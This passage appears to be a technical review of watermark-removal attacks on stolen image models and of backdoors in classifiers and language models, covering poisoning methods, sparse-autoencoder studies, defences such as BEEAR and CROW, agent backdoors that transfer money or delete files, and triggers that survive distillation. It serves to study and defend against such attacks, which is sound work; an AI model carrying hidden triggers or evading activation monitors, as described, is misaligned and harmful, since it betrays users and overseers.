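In a plain network, a layer can mix watermarked and ordinary images by not responding to the trigger. A residual block adds its input z_l to the output of F_l, so the trigger's effect on z_l reaches the next block even if F_l doesn't respond to the trigger. To mix the two groups, F_l has to cancel that effect. Larger networks also have more spare capacity to keep the watermark separate.

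The loss is awkward to compute in these networks because squared distances between long vectors can be so large that all the exponentials are practically zero. Frosst and colleagues switched to an angle-based distance to keep the calculation stable when they measured residual networks with large hidden layers.

Raising κ made the watermark more likely to survive copying but reduced accuracy. The same trade-off appears in T2S, where Mei and colleagues got a more durable watermark by giving the ordinary task less weight. Some loss of accuracy seems unavoidable when a thief sees only labels, because the watermark then has to change some of the labels the model returns for the thief's queries. Each change is a mistake if an unmarked model would have been right.

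*Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) describes this in a simple watermark that passed to copies very successfully. The marked network misclassified ordinary images that resembled the watermarked ones, and a thief who queried it with such images trained the copy on the mistakes. Most of the mistakes were in the source class, where accuracy fell sharply, though overall accuracy remained competitive.

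EWE may have the same problem, because it uses a source class chosen to resemble the target. Lukas and colleagues observed that a network can unlearn a whole class while its owner embeds this watermark, so they recommend reporting accuracy for each class separately. As with the repaired image-text models, an average over 1,000 classes would hardly change if the network unlearned one of them. In a network with ten equally common classes, an average loss of 0.81 points would amount to 8.1 points on the source class if the whole loss fell there.

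## Removing entangled watermarks, and a redesign that resists removal

A thief who has copied a model has full access to the copy's weights and can try to remove the watermark. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues studied copying followed by removal. They argue that entanglement defeats most existing removal methods, so tests with those methods made entangled watermarks look safer than they are. They designed a removal method that defeats Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), and then a watermark that withstands that method.

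### Measuring representation entanglement

Xiao and colleagues take a network's average representation of the watermarked inputs at each layer, and its average representation of ordinary inputs. Their representation entanglement score is the smallest cosine similarity between the two averages, ignoring sign, at any layer:

RE = min_l |cos(μ_w,l, μ_l)|,

where μ_w,l and μ_l are the watermarked and ordinary averages at layer l. The score is 0 if the averages are at right angles in even one layer. Xiao and colleagues use the minimum because they expect the least similar layer to be the bottleneck for copying.

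A high score doesn't mean that a clustering defence would miss the watermark, because the score compares only average representations. Suppose the ordinary representations are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and every watermarked one is (5, 5). The averages, (1, 1) and (5, 5), point in the same direction, so the score is 1, but the watermarked inputs form a tight cluster far from the others.

Two theorems connect the score to copying and removal. The theorem about copying assumes a linear model, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights. If all the outputs the thief collects are at right angles to the model's outputs on watermarked inputs, the copy can't reproduce the watermark. This is because the copy's output for any input is a weighted sum of the collected outputs, and such a sum can't equal a non-zero vector at right angles to all of them.

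This covers only the extreme case and concerns outputs, while the score measures hidden representations. EWE would not normally meet the condition because its target is a real class and the thief's queries include ordinary images of that class.

The theorem about removal assumes a multi-layer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers. It concerns the overlap between the gradients for watermarked and ordinary inputs, which Zhang and colleagues had used in their kernel analysis. According to the theorem, this overlap is at least

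N_w N × RE,

where N_w and N are the numbers of watermarked and ordinary inputs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a high score makes a watermark hard to remove.

The inequality can't hold in general, because the gradients depend on the size of the activations, which doesn't affect a cosine. A network with one hidden neuron and one output neuron, both with a weight of 1, is a counterexample when the watermarked and ordinary inputs are both 0.1. The score is 1, so the theorem requires an overlap of at least 1. But the gradient for each input is (0.1, 0.1), so the overlap is only 0.02. The theorem needs a further assumption about the size of the activations.

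Even with that assumption, a large overlap wouldn't prove that a watermark resists removal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the size of the overlap only weakly predicted which backdoors survived fine-pruning and NAD.

The experiments give the score better support. Across several watermarks and backdoors, success in copied models rose with the score and dropped sharply when the score was below 0.3. Even the BadNets patch passed to copies when its score was high enough. However, Xiao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate to get different scores, so the rate itself may explain part of the pattern.

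The Composite backdoor, whose trigger combines ordinary features, doesn't fit the claim that entanglement explains both why a backdoor passes to copies of a model and why it can be removed. It passed poorly to copies, and on CIFAR-10 its success rate stayed above 90% after seven of the eight earlier removal methods.

### A removal method aimed at the decision boundary

In EWE, the model's owner labels triggered images of one class as another, so the network has to place a decision boundary between each original image and its watermarked version. *Reliable Model Watermarking* had already argued that watermarks of this kind resist removal mainly because planting them severely distorts the network's decision boundaries.

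Xiao and colleagues' Watermark Removal attacK (WRK) disturbs these boundaries without searching for the trigger. The thief makes large changes to some clean images, in directions that raise the network's error, and labels them at random. The thief then fine-tunes the network on these images and correctly labelled clean ones. The random labels make the network less likely to give one consistent answer in the regions around ordinary images, where watermarked images are likely to lie. Adversarial training, a standard way to make networks more robust, uses smaller changes and correct labels, so it moves the boundaries less.

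WRK also replaces the last layer with a fresh one and uses the penalty from feature shift tuning to push the new weights away from the old ones.

On CIFAR-10, WRK cut EWE's success rate from 99.88% to 8.75%, while accuracy fell from 91.98% to 91.44%. Xiao and colleagues give the drop in success as 91.25%, which assumes a starting point of 100%. The actual drop was 91.13 points. A network that never had the watermark scored 17.53%, so WRK left the owner with no evidence of copying.

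Two of Xiao and colleagues' results contradict their statement that WRK brought every watermark's success rate below the rate for an unmarked network. After WRK, MEA-Defender, a newer watermark that combines two images, still succeeded 7.64% of the time, compared with 0.96% in an unmarked network. For the Blend trigger, the rates were 9.80% and 1.53%. An owner with a few hundred test images could probably still detect differences of this size.

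Which part of WRK is more effective depends on the watermark. Disturbing the boundary alone cut EWE's success rate to 12.30%, while feature shift tuning left it at 23.55%. For MEA-Defender on CIFAR-10, disturbing the boundary left a success rate of 72.15%, while feature shift tuning left 6.78%. The boundary explanation therefore fits EWE well, but the weight changes from feature shift tuning accounted for most of the drop in MEA-Defender's success rate.

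### Eight earlier removal methods

Xiao and colleagues say that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled watermarks. Among these, I-BAU searches for changes that mislead the network and trains it to resist them, and BTI-DBF is a form of trigger inversion that first identifies the features the network needs for clean images. The table gives EWE's success rates in percent. The copy is a stolen version of the CIFAR-10 network, and ImageNette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

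| Removal method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, copy | ImageNette, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.88 | 99.65 | 99.95 |
| Neural Cleanse | No class flagged | 96.67 | 99.61 |
| I-BAU | 99.97 | 99.15 | 99.12 |
| BTI-DBF | 12.65 | 10.21 | 92.59 |
| CLP | 95.60 | 99.98 | 98.75 |
| Fine-pruning | 99.99 | 81.67 | 98.72 |
| NAD | 99.98 | 99.58 | 98.56 |
| SEAM | 22.89 | 10.23 | 99.22 |
| Feature shift tuning | 23.55 | 5.31 | 69.14 |
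| WRK | 8.75 | 5.88 | 10.55 |

On CIFAR-10, the claim is wrong for three of the eight methods. After BTI-DBF, the watermark worked less often than in an unmarked network, and after SEAM or feature shift tuning, it worked only about five or six points more often. All three methods were even more effective on the copy. They lowered accuracy on the original network by 1.5 to 2.0 points, more than WRK did. Elsewhere in the paper, Xiao and colleagues themselves write that EWE is vulnerable to BTI-DBF and feature shift tuning.

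The claim holds up much better on ImageNette, where none of the eight came close to the unmarked rate of 14.29%. One reason may be that the thief had less clean data, since 10% of the training set was about 950 images, compared with 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNette network was also deeper.

The SEAM result on the original CIFAR-10 network calls for some caution. It varied by as much as 13 points between runs, and the paper lists exactly the same accuracy and success rate for adversarial training, which suggests a copying error. The result on the stolen copy doesn't have this problem.

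SEAM, from *Selective Amnesia* (2022), first trains the network on randomly labelled clean images to make it forget, then trains it on correct labels. WRK also uses random labels, but puts them on heavily altered images and trains on correct labels at the same time. In *Selective Amnesia*'s tests, an attack that could undermine this kind of forgetting had a higher success rate after the network relearned its task.

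In the newer study, EWE survived copying far better than in its original tests on CIFAR-10. The thief's queries in that study included ImageNet pictures unrelated to the task. Such varied queries may reveal more of the watermark, as synthetic images did in Mei and colleagues' experiments.

### Trigger inversion that starts with clean features

BTI-DBF's success on CIFAR-10 is surprising, because EWE is meant to prevent anyone from separating the watermark from the task. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, designed the method for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the target class. It splits the features with a mask m, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, by minimizing

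L(h(z ⊙ m), y) − L(h(z ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

over clean images. Here z is an image's representation, h is the rest of the network, y is the correct label, L is the error, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The best mask selects features that are enough to classify clean images correctly and leaves out features that would give wrong answers.

The defender then trains a second network to alter images so that the selected features stay nearly the same and the others change as much as possible. These altered images stand in for triggered ones. The defender fine-tunes the suspect network to label them correctly, then repeats the whole process several times.

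This procedure suits EWE better than Neural Cleanse does, because it doesn't need a single change that works on images of every class.

If EWE had fully merged the watermark with the task, no mask could have isolated it. The simplest explanation for the 12.65% is that some features on CIFAR-10 still mattered more to the watermark than to the task. But BTI-DBF doesn't depend entirely on the mask. When Xu, Huang and colleagues removed the mask and changed all the features as much as possible, the success rates of five of six ordinary backdoors still fell to between 16% and 36%. With the mask, all six fell below 8%. Some of BTI-DBF's effect on EWE may therefore come from training against large changes in the features, whether or not the mask isolated the right ones.

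The mask can also fail for reasons unrelated to entanglement. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, pointed out that the objective does not penalize selecting too many features. For BadNets and Blend, the mask filled to more than 98% of its maximum, which left the defender almost nothing to treat as the backdoor. BTI-DBF then detected only 5 of 20 networks with BadNets and none of 20 with Blend, and the Blend backdoor still worked every time after repair. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask raised detection to 18 of 20 networks with BadNets and all 20 with Blend.

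*REFINE* (2025) also found that BTI-DBF reconstructed the BadNets trigger well and the Blend trigger poorly. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, BTI-DBF left Blend's success rate at 77.96%. The method can thus remove a watermark designed for entanglement but fail to remove a simple overlay like Blend.

Results for the Composite backdoor conflict even more. Xu, Huang and colleagues used BTI-DBF to reduce its success rate from 97.10% to 1.88%, and suggested that a graded mask can separate features even when they are partly mixed. Xiao and colleagues used BTI-DBF on the same attack, with the same data set, type of network and share of clean data, but only reduced the success rate from 94.79% to 90.92%. Because these results differ so much, whether BTI-DBF succeeds or fails is not a reliable measure of how entangled a backdoor is.

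Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies to some extent on latent separation. They tested it against Adaptive-Blend, which suppresses that separation, and the method reduced the attack's success rate from 81.46% to 1.85%. They also trained a BadNets network so that the features outside the mask could classify clean images too, and the method reduced that attack's success rate to 0.78%. Separating clean features first can therefore work even when an attack is designed to make them hard to separate, at least on CIFAR-10.

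### Copying with an independent encoder

A thief may be able to avoid copying the watermark in the first place. In *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on unlabelled images without using the victim's model. They queried that model only for class labels and used the labels to train a classifier on top of the encoder, keeping the encoder's weights fixed.

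MEA-Defender's watermark worked 100% of the time in the original CIFAR-10 network and 45.40% of the time in an ordinary copy, but only 2.33% of the time in a copy made this way. The copy's accuracy was 87.47%, slightly higher than the original's 86.08%. EWE's success rate fell to 5.50%, but this is weaker evidence because the rate was only 26.88% in the original.

An entangled watermark may survive copying partly because the copy learns representations similar to the original's, which would explain these results. The owner can train the original network to represent watermarked and ordinary images similarly, but has no influence over an encoder that never learns from that network's outputs.

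### A watermark made from an invented class

To embed Xiao and colleagues' Class-Feature Watermark (CFW), the owner collects pictures from several classes unrelated to the model's task and trains the model to give them all the same label. The watermark has no trigger pattern. For CIFAR-10, it used 150 pictures from ten classes outside the dataset. A model trained without the watermark should scatter these pictures across many labels, because they have no natural class in common.

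There is no pair of original and altered images in this design, and so no boundary between them for WRK to disturb. But an unusual class could still disappear when a thief copies the model. To prevent this, the owner fine-tunes the model to minimize

L_task − λ₁ L_similarity + λ₂ L_cluster.

The first term preserves the model's answers on both ordinary and watermark images. L_similarity adds up the cosines between their average representations across layers, so the minus sign rewards entanglement. L_cluster is the average, over pairs of watermark images i and j, of

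|(z_i − z_j)V|,

where z_i and z_j are their representations, and the columns of V are the main directions along which ordinary images vary. Xiao and colleagues use kernel theory to argue that copying distorts representations mainly along these directions. If the watermark images barely differ along them, they should move together and stay in one cluster.

This table shows the effect of each loss on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give success rates in copies before any attempt at removal. EWE uses the soft nearest neighbour loss.

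| Extra loss | Entanglement score | Original's accuracy | Watermark label | Either of two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.70% | 57.33% | 70.00% |
| Soft nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 90.13% | 73.33% | 77.33% |
| Similarity | 0.92 | 93.31% | 92.00% | 94.00% |
| Clustering | 0.04 | 93.40% | 68.67% | 84.00% |
| Similarity and clustering | 0.75 | 93.26% | 91.33% | 94.00% |

The similarity loss did the most to help the watermark survive copying, and it reduced accuracy much less than the older loss did. Its higher entanglement score is less impressive because the loss directly increases the cosines that the score measures.

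The score only partly predicts what the copies inherited. With the clustering loss alone, the score was close to zero, but the copies gave the watermark label more often than when the score was 0.19. This is evidence against the idea that nearly perpendicular averages in one layer are enough to prevent copying. One possible reason is that the watermark consists of real photographs, which may have more in common with the thief's unrelated queries than an artificial trigger does.

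### Checking for a cluster

After removal, many watermark images may still move together to the same new label. Xiao and colleagues therefore add the share of images that get the watermark label to the share that get one other label, which they call the deformation label. On CIFAR-10, the two labels were 0 and 3. They found that the images tend to move to the class whose main direction of variation is most nearly opposite to that of the watermark's class. The owner can use this to choose the deformation label in advance. Choosing it after seeing the results would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

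The table gives success rates in copied models. CIFAR-20 groups the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, DBPedia is a text data set, and Speech Commands contains spoken words.

| Data | Two labels, before removal | Two labels, after WRK | Watermark label only, after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.00% | 79.33% | 65.60% |
| CIFAR-20 | 85.33% | 70.67% | 56.00% |
| ImageNette | 86.67% | 76.67% | 61.33% |
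| DBPedia | 97.33% | 88.72% | 73.45% |
| Speech Commands | 95.00% | 82.12% | 70.12% |

After copying and removal, the rate fell as low as 64.67%, with a second copying method on CIFAR-20, which is below the 70.15% minimum given in the paper's summary. This is still well above the 6.67% to 15.39% measured for unmarked models. CFW reduced the original models' accuracy by less than half a percentage point on four of the data sets and by 2.7 points on ImageNette.

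Counting two labels instead of one adds 12 to 15 points to the rate after removal, but that accounts for only a small part of CFW's advantage. EWE's rate on a CIFAR-10 copy after WRK was 5.88% with one label and 22.34% with two.

The invented class alone is not enough to resist WRK. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used the clustering loss to train a CFW network, and WRK then cut the share of images with the watermark label from 100% to 19.60%. The images still formed a cluster, so the clustering test could detect the watermark after the ordinary test had failed. The similarity loss, which creates the entanglement, does more to preserve the watermark label.

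The class-level design's contribution is harder to isolate. Xiao and colleagues didn't add the similarity and clustering losses to a watermark with an ordinary trigger, so part of CFW's advantage over EWE could come from those losses. A fair test would train both designs with the same losses and then apply WRK to each.

An owner also has to show that honest models don't react to the watermark the same way. For another watermark, MAT, Luan and colleagues found that honest models gave the expected answers 45.40% of the time on average, so a copy's score of 44.49% was no evidence of theft. They recommend comparing a suspect model with both the marked model and an honest one. For CFW, the risk is that an honest model happens to process unrelated pictures similarly. Xiao and colleagues reduce this risk by rejecting picture sets too far from the ordinary data.

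On CIFAR-10 copies, Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF were both more effective against CFW than WRK, reducing the two-label rate to 72.67%, compared with 79.33% for WRK. Xiao and colleagues didn't design a removal method specifically for invented classes, and Luan and colleagues didn't include CFW in their tests. Copying with an independent encoder would be a harder test of CFW, because nothing in particular would lead such an encoder to put the owner's unrelated pictures in one cluster.

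## Shared features in backdoored language models

A backdoor and the ordinary task may use different features even when clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Networks often represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron can take part in several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts, and in 2026 two teams used them to examine backdoored language models. One team looked for entanglement, meaning features that a backdoor shares with the ordinary task. The other looked for features that different backdoors share, which the ordinary task may not use.

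### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. If r is the vector of activations at one layer, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc(r − b)) and r̂ = W_dec z + b.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and σ sets most entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so r̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant b. Training brings r̂ as close to r as possible.

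Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean the third concept alone or the first two together. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few active features, so it represents these activations with the third feature alone. If the third concept is a trigger, the backdoor shares both neurons with the ordinary task but has its own feature. An autoencoder without that feature would represent the trigger as a mixture of the two ordinary features.

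### Wrong labels, correct labels and four types of feature

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the data sets AG News (news topics), SST-2 (film reviews) and LLM-LAT (safety training). The trigger was a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a sentence style. The poisoned examples had wrong labels in half of the 54 cases, while in the other half the trigger appeared only in correctly labeled examples of the target class.

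The team ran each backdoored model and a clean model on texts with and without the trigger. Let g be the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the original one. The interaction effect is

(g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC),

where the first letter stands for the poisoned or clean model and the second for triggered or clean text. It measures how much more the trigger does in the backdoored model than in the clean one. For Gemma on AG News with wrong labels, it made up at least 86.6% of the total shift towards the attacker's label.

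To trace the shift to individual features, Zeng, Niu and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by

w_i · d,

where w_i is the feature's direction and d is the difference between the output weights for the two labels. The result is the feature's contribution to g. They kept about 60 features per case, those whose contributions differed most between the clean model on clean text and the backdoored model on triggered text. They then sorted these features into four types by their average activations. The table gives one example of each.

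| Type | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, clean text | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

An interaction feature becomes strongly active only when the backdoored model's input contains the trigger, while a suppressed feature's activation drops when the trigger is present. A weight-modified feature is more active in the backdoored model with or without the trigger. Zeng, Niu and colleagues describe mixed features as serving both normal computation and the backdoor.

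For Gemma on AG News, wrong labels produced 27 to 35 interaction features among the top 60, compared with 10 to 16 for correct labels. Wrong labels also produced fewer mixed features, 9 to 13 compared with 23 to 26. The other models and data sets showed the same contrast, although wrong labels sometimes produced as few as 22 interaction features. This table gives the shares across all 54 cases.

| Type | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
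|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Weight-modified | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 45.9% |

The contrast fits Qi and colleagues' explanation that a model learns an exaggerated signal for the trigger from wrongly labelled poisoned examples. However, correctly labelled poisoned examples also formed a separate cluster in the supervised image classifiers that Li, Pang and colleagues studied.

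### What BEEAR and CROW assume

BEEAR and CROW are two defences that fine-tune a language model without knowing the trigger. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, observed that a trigger moves the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Their defence searches for a single shift δ that could stand in for the trigger. It adds δ to the activations at one layer and minimizes, on average over a set of harmful requests x,

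L(f(x, δ), "Sure") − L(f(x, δ), refusal),

where L is the model's error in producing the given answer. The defender then trains the model to refuse even when δ is present, while also training it on ordinary prompts to preserve its abilities, and repeats both steps.

BEEAR cut the success rates of eight backdoors in Llama 2 and Mistral models from 47–95% to at most 7.5%. To use it, the defender needs a rough idea of what the attacker wants. Zeng, Sun and colleagues warn that it may fail if, for example, the defender trains against harmful answers in general but the backdoor inserts a particular web link.

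Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, assume that a trigger causes abrupt changes between one layer and the next. Their defence penalizes

1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1}),

averaged over layers and word positions, where h_l is the activation vector at layer l. To imitate a trigger, it first alters the input slightly in the direction that increases this penalty. The model then trains on 100 clean examples to reduce the penalty and its ordinary error together.

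After CROW, the average success rate across five attacks was between 0.5% and 7.0% for each combination of model and task. The highest single result was 25%, for a backdoor that made a Llama 2 model refuse harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples left that backdoor with a success rate of 84%.

Both teams tested attacks that teach the model a response chosen by the attacker, which is equivalent to a wrong label. Zeng, Niu and colleagues also tested the defences, along with two others, on correctly labelled poison. Of the two additions, RepGuard tries to separate backdoor features from the rest, and DeCE changes the training loss. The table gives the range of average attack success rates across the three models.

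| Defence | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 11–17% | 85–90% |
| CROW | 10–16% | 85–91% |
| RepGuard | 85–92% | 22–31% |
| DeCE | 52–60% | 58–63% |

BEEAR and CROW did little against correctly labelled poison. Zeng, Niu and colleagues argue that both defences rely on the trigger producing a distinct signal, which interaction features provide but mixed features don't. Backdoors with many mixed features are hard to remove with defences that rely on an isolated signal, but RepGuard's results show that they aren't hard to remove in general. The backdoors that RepGuard failed to remove were the isolated ones.

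Some of the study's figures are doubtful. It lists identical attack success rates before defence for all three models, but gives different ones elsewhere. For one attack on Llama, the two figures are 98.2% and 64.5%. But the gap between the two kinds of poison is too large to result from these inconsistencies.

### Whether the feature types show entanglement

The sorting rule labels a feature "mixed" if it fits none of the other three categories, so the label depends heavily on how those categories are defined. A feature counts as an interaction feature only if its activation in the backdoored model on triggered text is more than twice the sum of its highest other activation and a small allowance. The mixed feature in the example reached 52.9 and needed about 64. At 70 it would have counted as an interaction feature, although it would have been just as active in normal use. A feature with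 activations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.3 counts as mixed because the allowance is at least 0.5, even though the feature is almost inactive without the backdoor.

The size of the contrast also depends on the autoencoder. With one alternative autoencoder for Gemma, interaction features made up 35.6% of the top features for wrong labels and 29.8% for correct ones, so most of the difference disappeared. With an alternative for Llama, the shares were 85.9% and 4.3%. The direction of the contrast was the same in every check.

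Some of the checks contradict the stated rule. Raising the rule's thresholds makes it harder for a feature to count as an interaction feature, so the share of these features can't rise. But for wrongly labelled poison in Llama, the reported share rises from 38% with the loosest thresholds to 99% with the strictest. Either the description of the rule or some of the numbers must be wrong, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

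Another problem is that the team used existing public autoencoders instead of training new ones on the backdoored models. If an autoencoder has no feature for the backdoor's direction, it can only represent that direction by combining other features, as in the example with two neurons. An isolated backdoor could then look like a mixture of ordinary features. Zeng, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders with high reconstruction error may miss relevant directions or split them up.

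Even a perfect autoencoder would show only that a feature is active in both situations, not that the ordinary task needs it. The team intervened on features by replacing their activations with reference values from a clean model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, no attack succeeded more than 15.4% of the time, and accuracy stayed within one point of a clean model's. But they selected these features differently, by how far their activations departed from those on clean text, so the experiment doesn't confirm the role of the features they had sorted into types. They also reported results for the setting with the lowest attack success rate, which a defender couldn't identify without the trigger.

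Replacing an activation with a clean value may preserve the feature's contribution to the ordinary task. A better test of entanglement would be to delete the mixed features and check whether accuracy falls more than it does after deleting the interaction features.

### Features that different backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether backdoors with different triggers and effects use the same features. For each of three backdoors, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean Qwen3 model and its backdoored version, then recorded the ten features whose activations differed most between the two. One backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, another made it answer with a fixed threatening sentence, and the third locked the model unless the prompt contained a password. Five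 features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

The team then tested these features on four other backdoors by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations,

h′ = h + α d_i.

A negative α suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it. The table shows how much suppressing each feature reduced the attack success rate, in percent. The "country" backdoor makes the model give unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country. Two backdoors make the model misjudge the tone of reviews, one planted by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly.

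| Feature | Refusal | Country | Reviews, fine-tuned | Reviews, weights edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 22 |
| F25828 | 100 | 81 | 0 | 5 |
| F33881 | 44 | 79 | 96 | 42 |
| F40485 | 68 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| F59906 | 30 | 65 | 0 | 3 |

Feature F33881 affected all four backdoors, which is good evidence that different backdoors can share a feature. No feature removed all of them, and the backdoor planted by editing the weights was the least affected.

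Amplifying a feature on clean prompts sometimes produced the backdoor's behaviour without the trigger. Amplifying F3459 did this on 89% of prompts for the fine-tuned review backdoor. This is weaker evidence, because adding a much more general direction produced the wrong judgement on every clean review for both review backdoors, yet subtracting it barely weakened either of them. Mahmoud and colleagues derived that direction from questions such as whether the model was being honest.

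None of this shows that the ordinary task uses the shared features. In another experiment, the team removed the shared directions from the model's activations during training on poisoned data. The backdoor for harmful requests then succeeded only 3% of the time, compared with 95% after normal training. On average, the Gemma and Llama models scored slightly higher on a general knowledge test than they did after normal training, so they could learn without relying on those directions. The two Qwen models scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test, so their results can't be used to judge whether they lost knowledge.

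Two of the harder cases look more like entanglement. Refusal backdoors often survived this kind of training, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that they reuse the mechanisms the model needs to refuse harmful requests. Suppressing F25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely, but the team didn't report whether the model could still refuse when it should.

The other case is a backdoor, designed by another team, that makes a model favour Israel in its answers whenever the date is in 2027. The five features shared by the other backdoors had no reliable effect on it. Only two features controlled the bias, and both normally respond to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel.

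### Detecting backdoors the classifier has not seen

If backdoors share features, a detector for one might also detect others. Mahmoud and colleagues took the ten features that changed most in the backdoor for harmful requests and trained a small classifier on their activations to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. They then applied the classifier to other backdoors without retraining it.

They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The published averages run from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, but they include the backdoor that the classifier was trained on and use whichever of two types of classifier did better for each model. Without the training backdoor, the averages run from 0.56 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for the larger Gemma 3 model. These averages exclude the backdoor planted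 by editing weights, on which the classifier scored 0.52.

The classifier therefore picks up a real but weak signal in most of the models. Triggered prompts are rare in practice, so at this level of accuracy nearly all of its alarms would be false. Models can also learn to evade monitors that read their activations, and the team didn't test the detector against an attacker who expected it.

### What later training erases or redirects

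Features shared between backdoors could also help defenders remove them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second, known backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Qwen3 model that used tools to handle files, email and bank accounts. The triggers were places, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style, and the harmful actions included transferring money and deleting files.

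The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of 115 runs. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the original backdoor:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Partly survived | 10 |

In a rerouted backdoor, the model still recognizes the original trigger but no longer performs the original action. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, it performed the second backdoor's action at least half the time. Huang and colleagues could measure recognition separately from action because they trained the model to announce each trigger with a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!"

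Triggers of the same type used the same phrase. When the two backdoors had triggers of the same type, the original action never persisted, and the second action was more likely to replace it. This is probably because the second backdoor reused the link from the phrase to an action and changed the action. But the researchers built this overlap into the training examples, so the result doesn't show that independent attackers' backdoors would overlap in the same way.

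Training the model to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 tests. Training it to announce the second trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18. In most of these tests, the second backdoor had already erased or weakened the original, so the results provide less evidence about the most persistent original backdoors.

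The repaired models may keep part of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues examined one of them with a method that estimates the model's top candidate words from the activations at each layer. The model answered normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the trigger were still among the top candidates in its middle layers. They didn't test whether brief retraining would bring back the harmful action, as it did in the repaired image classifiers that Min, Qin and colleagues studied.

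Planting two to four backdoors at once made them harder to erase. Adding a further backdoor erased 28 of 78 (36%), compared with 56% of backdoors planted alone. But when the defender knew one of the triggers and trained the model to ignore it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models also fell below 5%.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on details of the poisoned examples unrelated to its trigger or action. The team took five backdoors that had survived the planting of a second backdoor and replanted them using examples written by a different language model. Both the original and replanted versions worked every time at first, but the second backdoor erased four of the five replanted ones.

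## Backdoors built on patterns already present in clean data

Most triggers described so far, such as a sticker, a warped image or a rare word, are absent from ordinary data. An attacker can also choose a pattern that some ordinary inputs already have. Clean data then activate the backdoor regularly, so it can pass through distillation, which removes most other backdoors. Such a trigger also blurs the definition of a backdoor, because the model misbehaves on some inputs that nobody has altered.

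Distillation normally doesn't transfer a backdoor with an artificial trigger, because the student is never trained on the teacher's responses to that trigger. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee and colleagues call this a support mismatch because triggered inputs lie outside the range of inputs in clean data.

In the earlier example with two features, the trigger set f2 to 3, while f2 was 0 on all clean data. Suppose instead that f2 is 3 on 3% of clean inputs. If a student puts no weight on f2, its outputs now differ from the teacher's on those inputs, so it has to learn w2. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a pattern in 3% of them would appear about 38,000 times in each pass through the data.

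### A backdoor that passes through distillation

Lee and colleagues find a pattern that a few percent of the training images already share, then relabel those images as the target class without altering the images themselves. The attacker triggers the backdoor by giving another image the same pattern. In the spatial version, the pattern is the content of one small region. In the frequency version, it is the image's coarse structure, such as broad areas of light and dark.

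They compared both versions with four artificial triggers on ImageNet. The attacker trained the teacher, a ResNet-50, and the victim distilled it into a smaller ResNet-18 using clean images.

| Attack | Success in teacher | Success in student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.74% | 70.50% |
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% | 76.46% | 70.97% |
| Reflection | 97.73% | 0.80% | 75.65% | 70.45% |
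| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 76.19% | 70.75% |
| Blend | 99.89% | 0.10% | 75.98% | 70.37% |
| Spatial pattern | 99.95% | 96.23% | 73.12% | 68.52% |
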